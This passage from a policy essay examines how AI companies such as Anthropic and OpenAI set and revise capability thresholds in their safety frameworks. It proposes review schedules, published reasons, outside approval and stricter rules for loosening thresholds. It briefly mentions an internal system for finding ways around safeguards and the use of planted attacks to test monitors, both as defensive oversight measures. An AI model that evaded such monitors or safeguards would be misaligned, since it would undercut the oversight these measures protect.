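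While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned in a revised prospectus on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet that threshold. According to Ghosts in the Machine, the 26 October version had no such warning, and the company added that it might rewrite the policy. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document dated 9 November stated that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Oddly, Anthropic told investors the next day that it *had* met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models".

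As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The response-time rule supports Anthropic's approach, since a company that waits for the ability to appear may have no time to prepare. But if a company crosses the threshold when it expects a model to have the ability, the threshold is again based on a forecast, which outsiders can't check by testing a model.

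The motives are no easier to separate. As TechCrunch pointed out about the prospectus, a company selling shares must disclose its risks, but it also benefits if investors believe its research is accelerating. Anthropic may have had good evidence for its decision, but the people best placed to judge that evidence all worked for the company.

### Rules for revising a threshold

A threshold that can never change would be worse than one that changes too easily, because the people who write it will make mistakes. The practical problem is how to allow changes only for good reasons. Four remedies may help.

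OpenAI promised to review its framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. It may have held one without changing the text, which the promise allows. The rewrite it announced that August followed an attack and an alarming test result. Fixed review dates make it less likely that the latest event will determine what gets reviewed, but a year is a long time when new models appear every few months. A company could review its thresholds every six months and allow emergency changes in between, but only to make the thresholds stricter. These changes would lapse at the next review unless someone made the case for keeping them.

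**Published reasons.** Anthropic publishes its reasons fairly well. It releases marked-up copies of most new versions, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves goals that the company has finished or changed. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as hundreds of outside testers had. Readers can see the goal's original wording, its target date of January 2027, and the company's claim that it finished in October 2026.

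The reasons for changing a threshold aren't enough to show how far it has moved. When statisticians change how they calculate a price index, they usually publish the old and new versions side by side for a while. AI companies could likewise test the same model against the old and new thresholds. If the model crosses only one, the difference is due to the change in definition.

**Outside approval.** Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. METR (2026) is an example of a useful outside review. Anthropic was planning to change its report during the process, so METR published separate reviews of the original text and the expected revision, and explained the differences. Outside reviewers can embarrass a company, but they can't stop it from changing a threshold.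 At OpenAI, leadership can decide without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group.

In November, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for a law with five elements, including compulsory risk assessments and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that regulators could block both public releases and internal training. Only an authority over all the companies can deal with the argument that rivals will carry on regardless. But news coverage can influence regulators too, and elected politicians can press them to act after a frightening incident or to back off when an industry complains. Regulators would therefore need to set review dates and publish their reasons, as much as the companies do.

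It makes sense to require more evidence for loosening a threshold than for tightening one, because companies have a steady commercial interest in weaker thresholds. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have needed evidence about persuasion itself, not only new criteria, before it stopped testing for persuasion. Anthropic would have needed someone else's agreement before it dropped its commitment to pause.

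The drawback is that mistakes gradually make the threshold too strict. Suppose reviewers consider five proposals to tighten it and five to loosen it, all at times when nothing relevant has changed. If they wrongly accept three of the proposals to tighten and one of the proposals to loosen, the threshold ends up two steps stricter for no reason. Over the years, this could produce safeguards that take a lot of effort and prevent little harm. Some supporters of Anthropic's 2026 revision similarly complained that old requirements had begun to distort the company's safety work.

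Expiry dates on emergency measures reduce this problem, as long as a quiet period doesn't count as proof that a measure is unnecessary. Planted attacks could show whether a security team stays alert, and they would also provide better evidence than a quiet period. If OpenAI's monitors caught nearly all of them, and real violations stayed rare across many thousands of runs, the company could show an outsider a reason to relax the rules.
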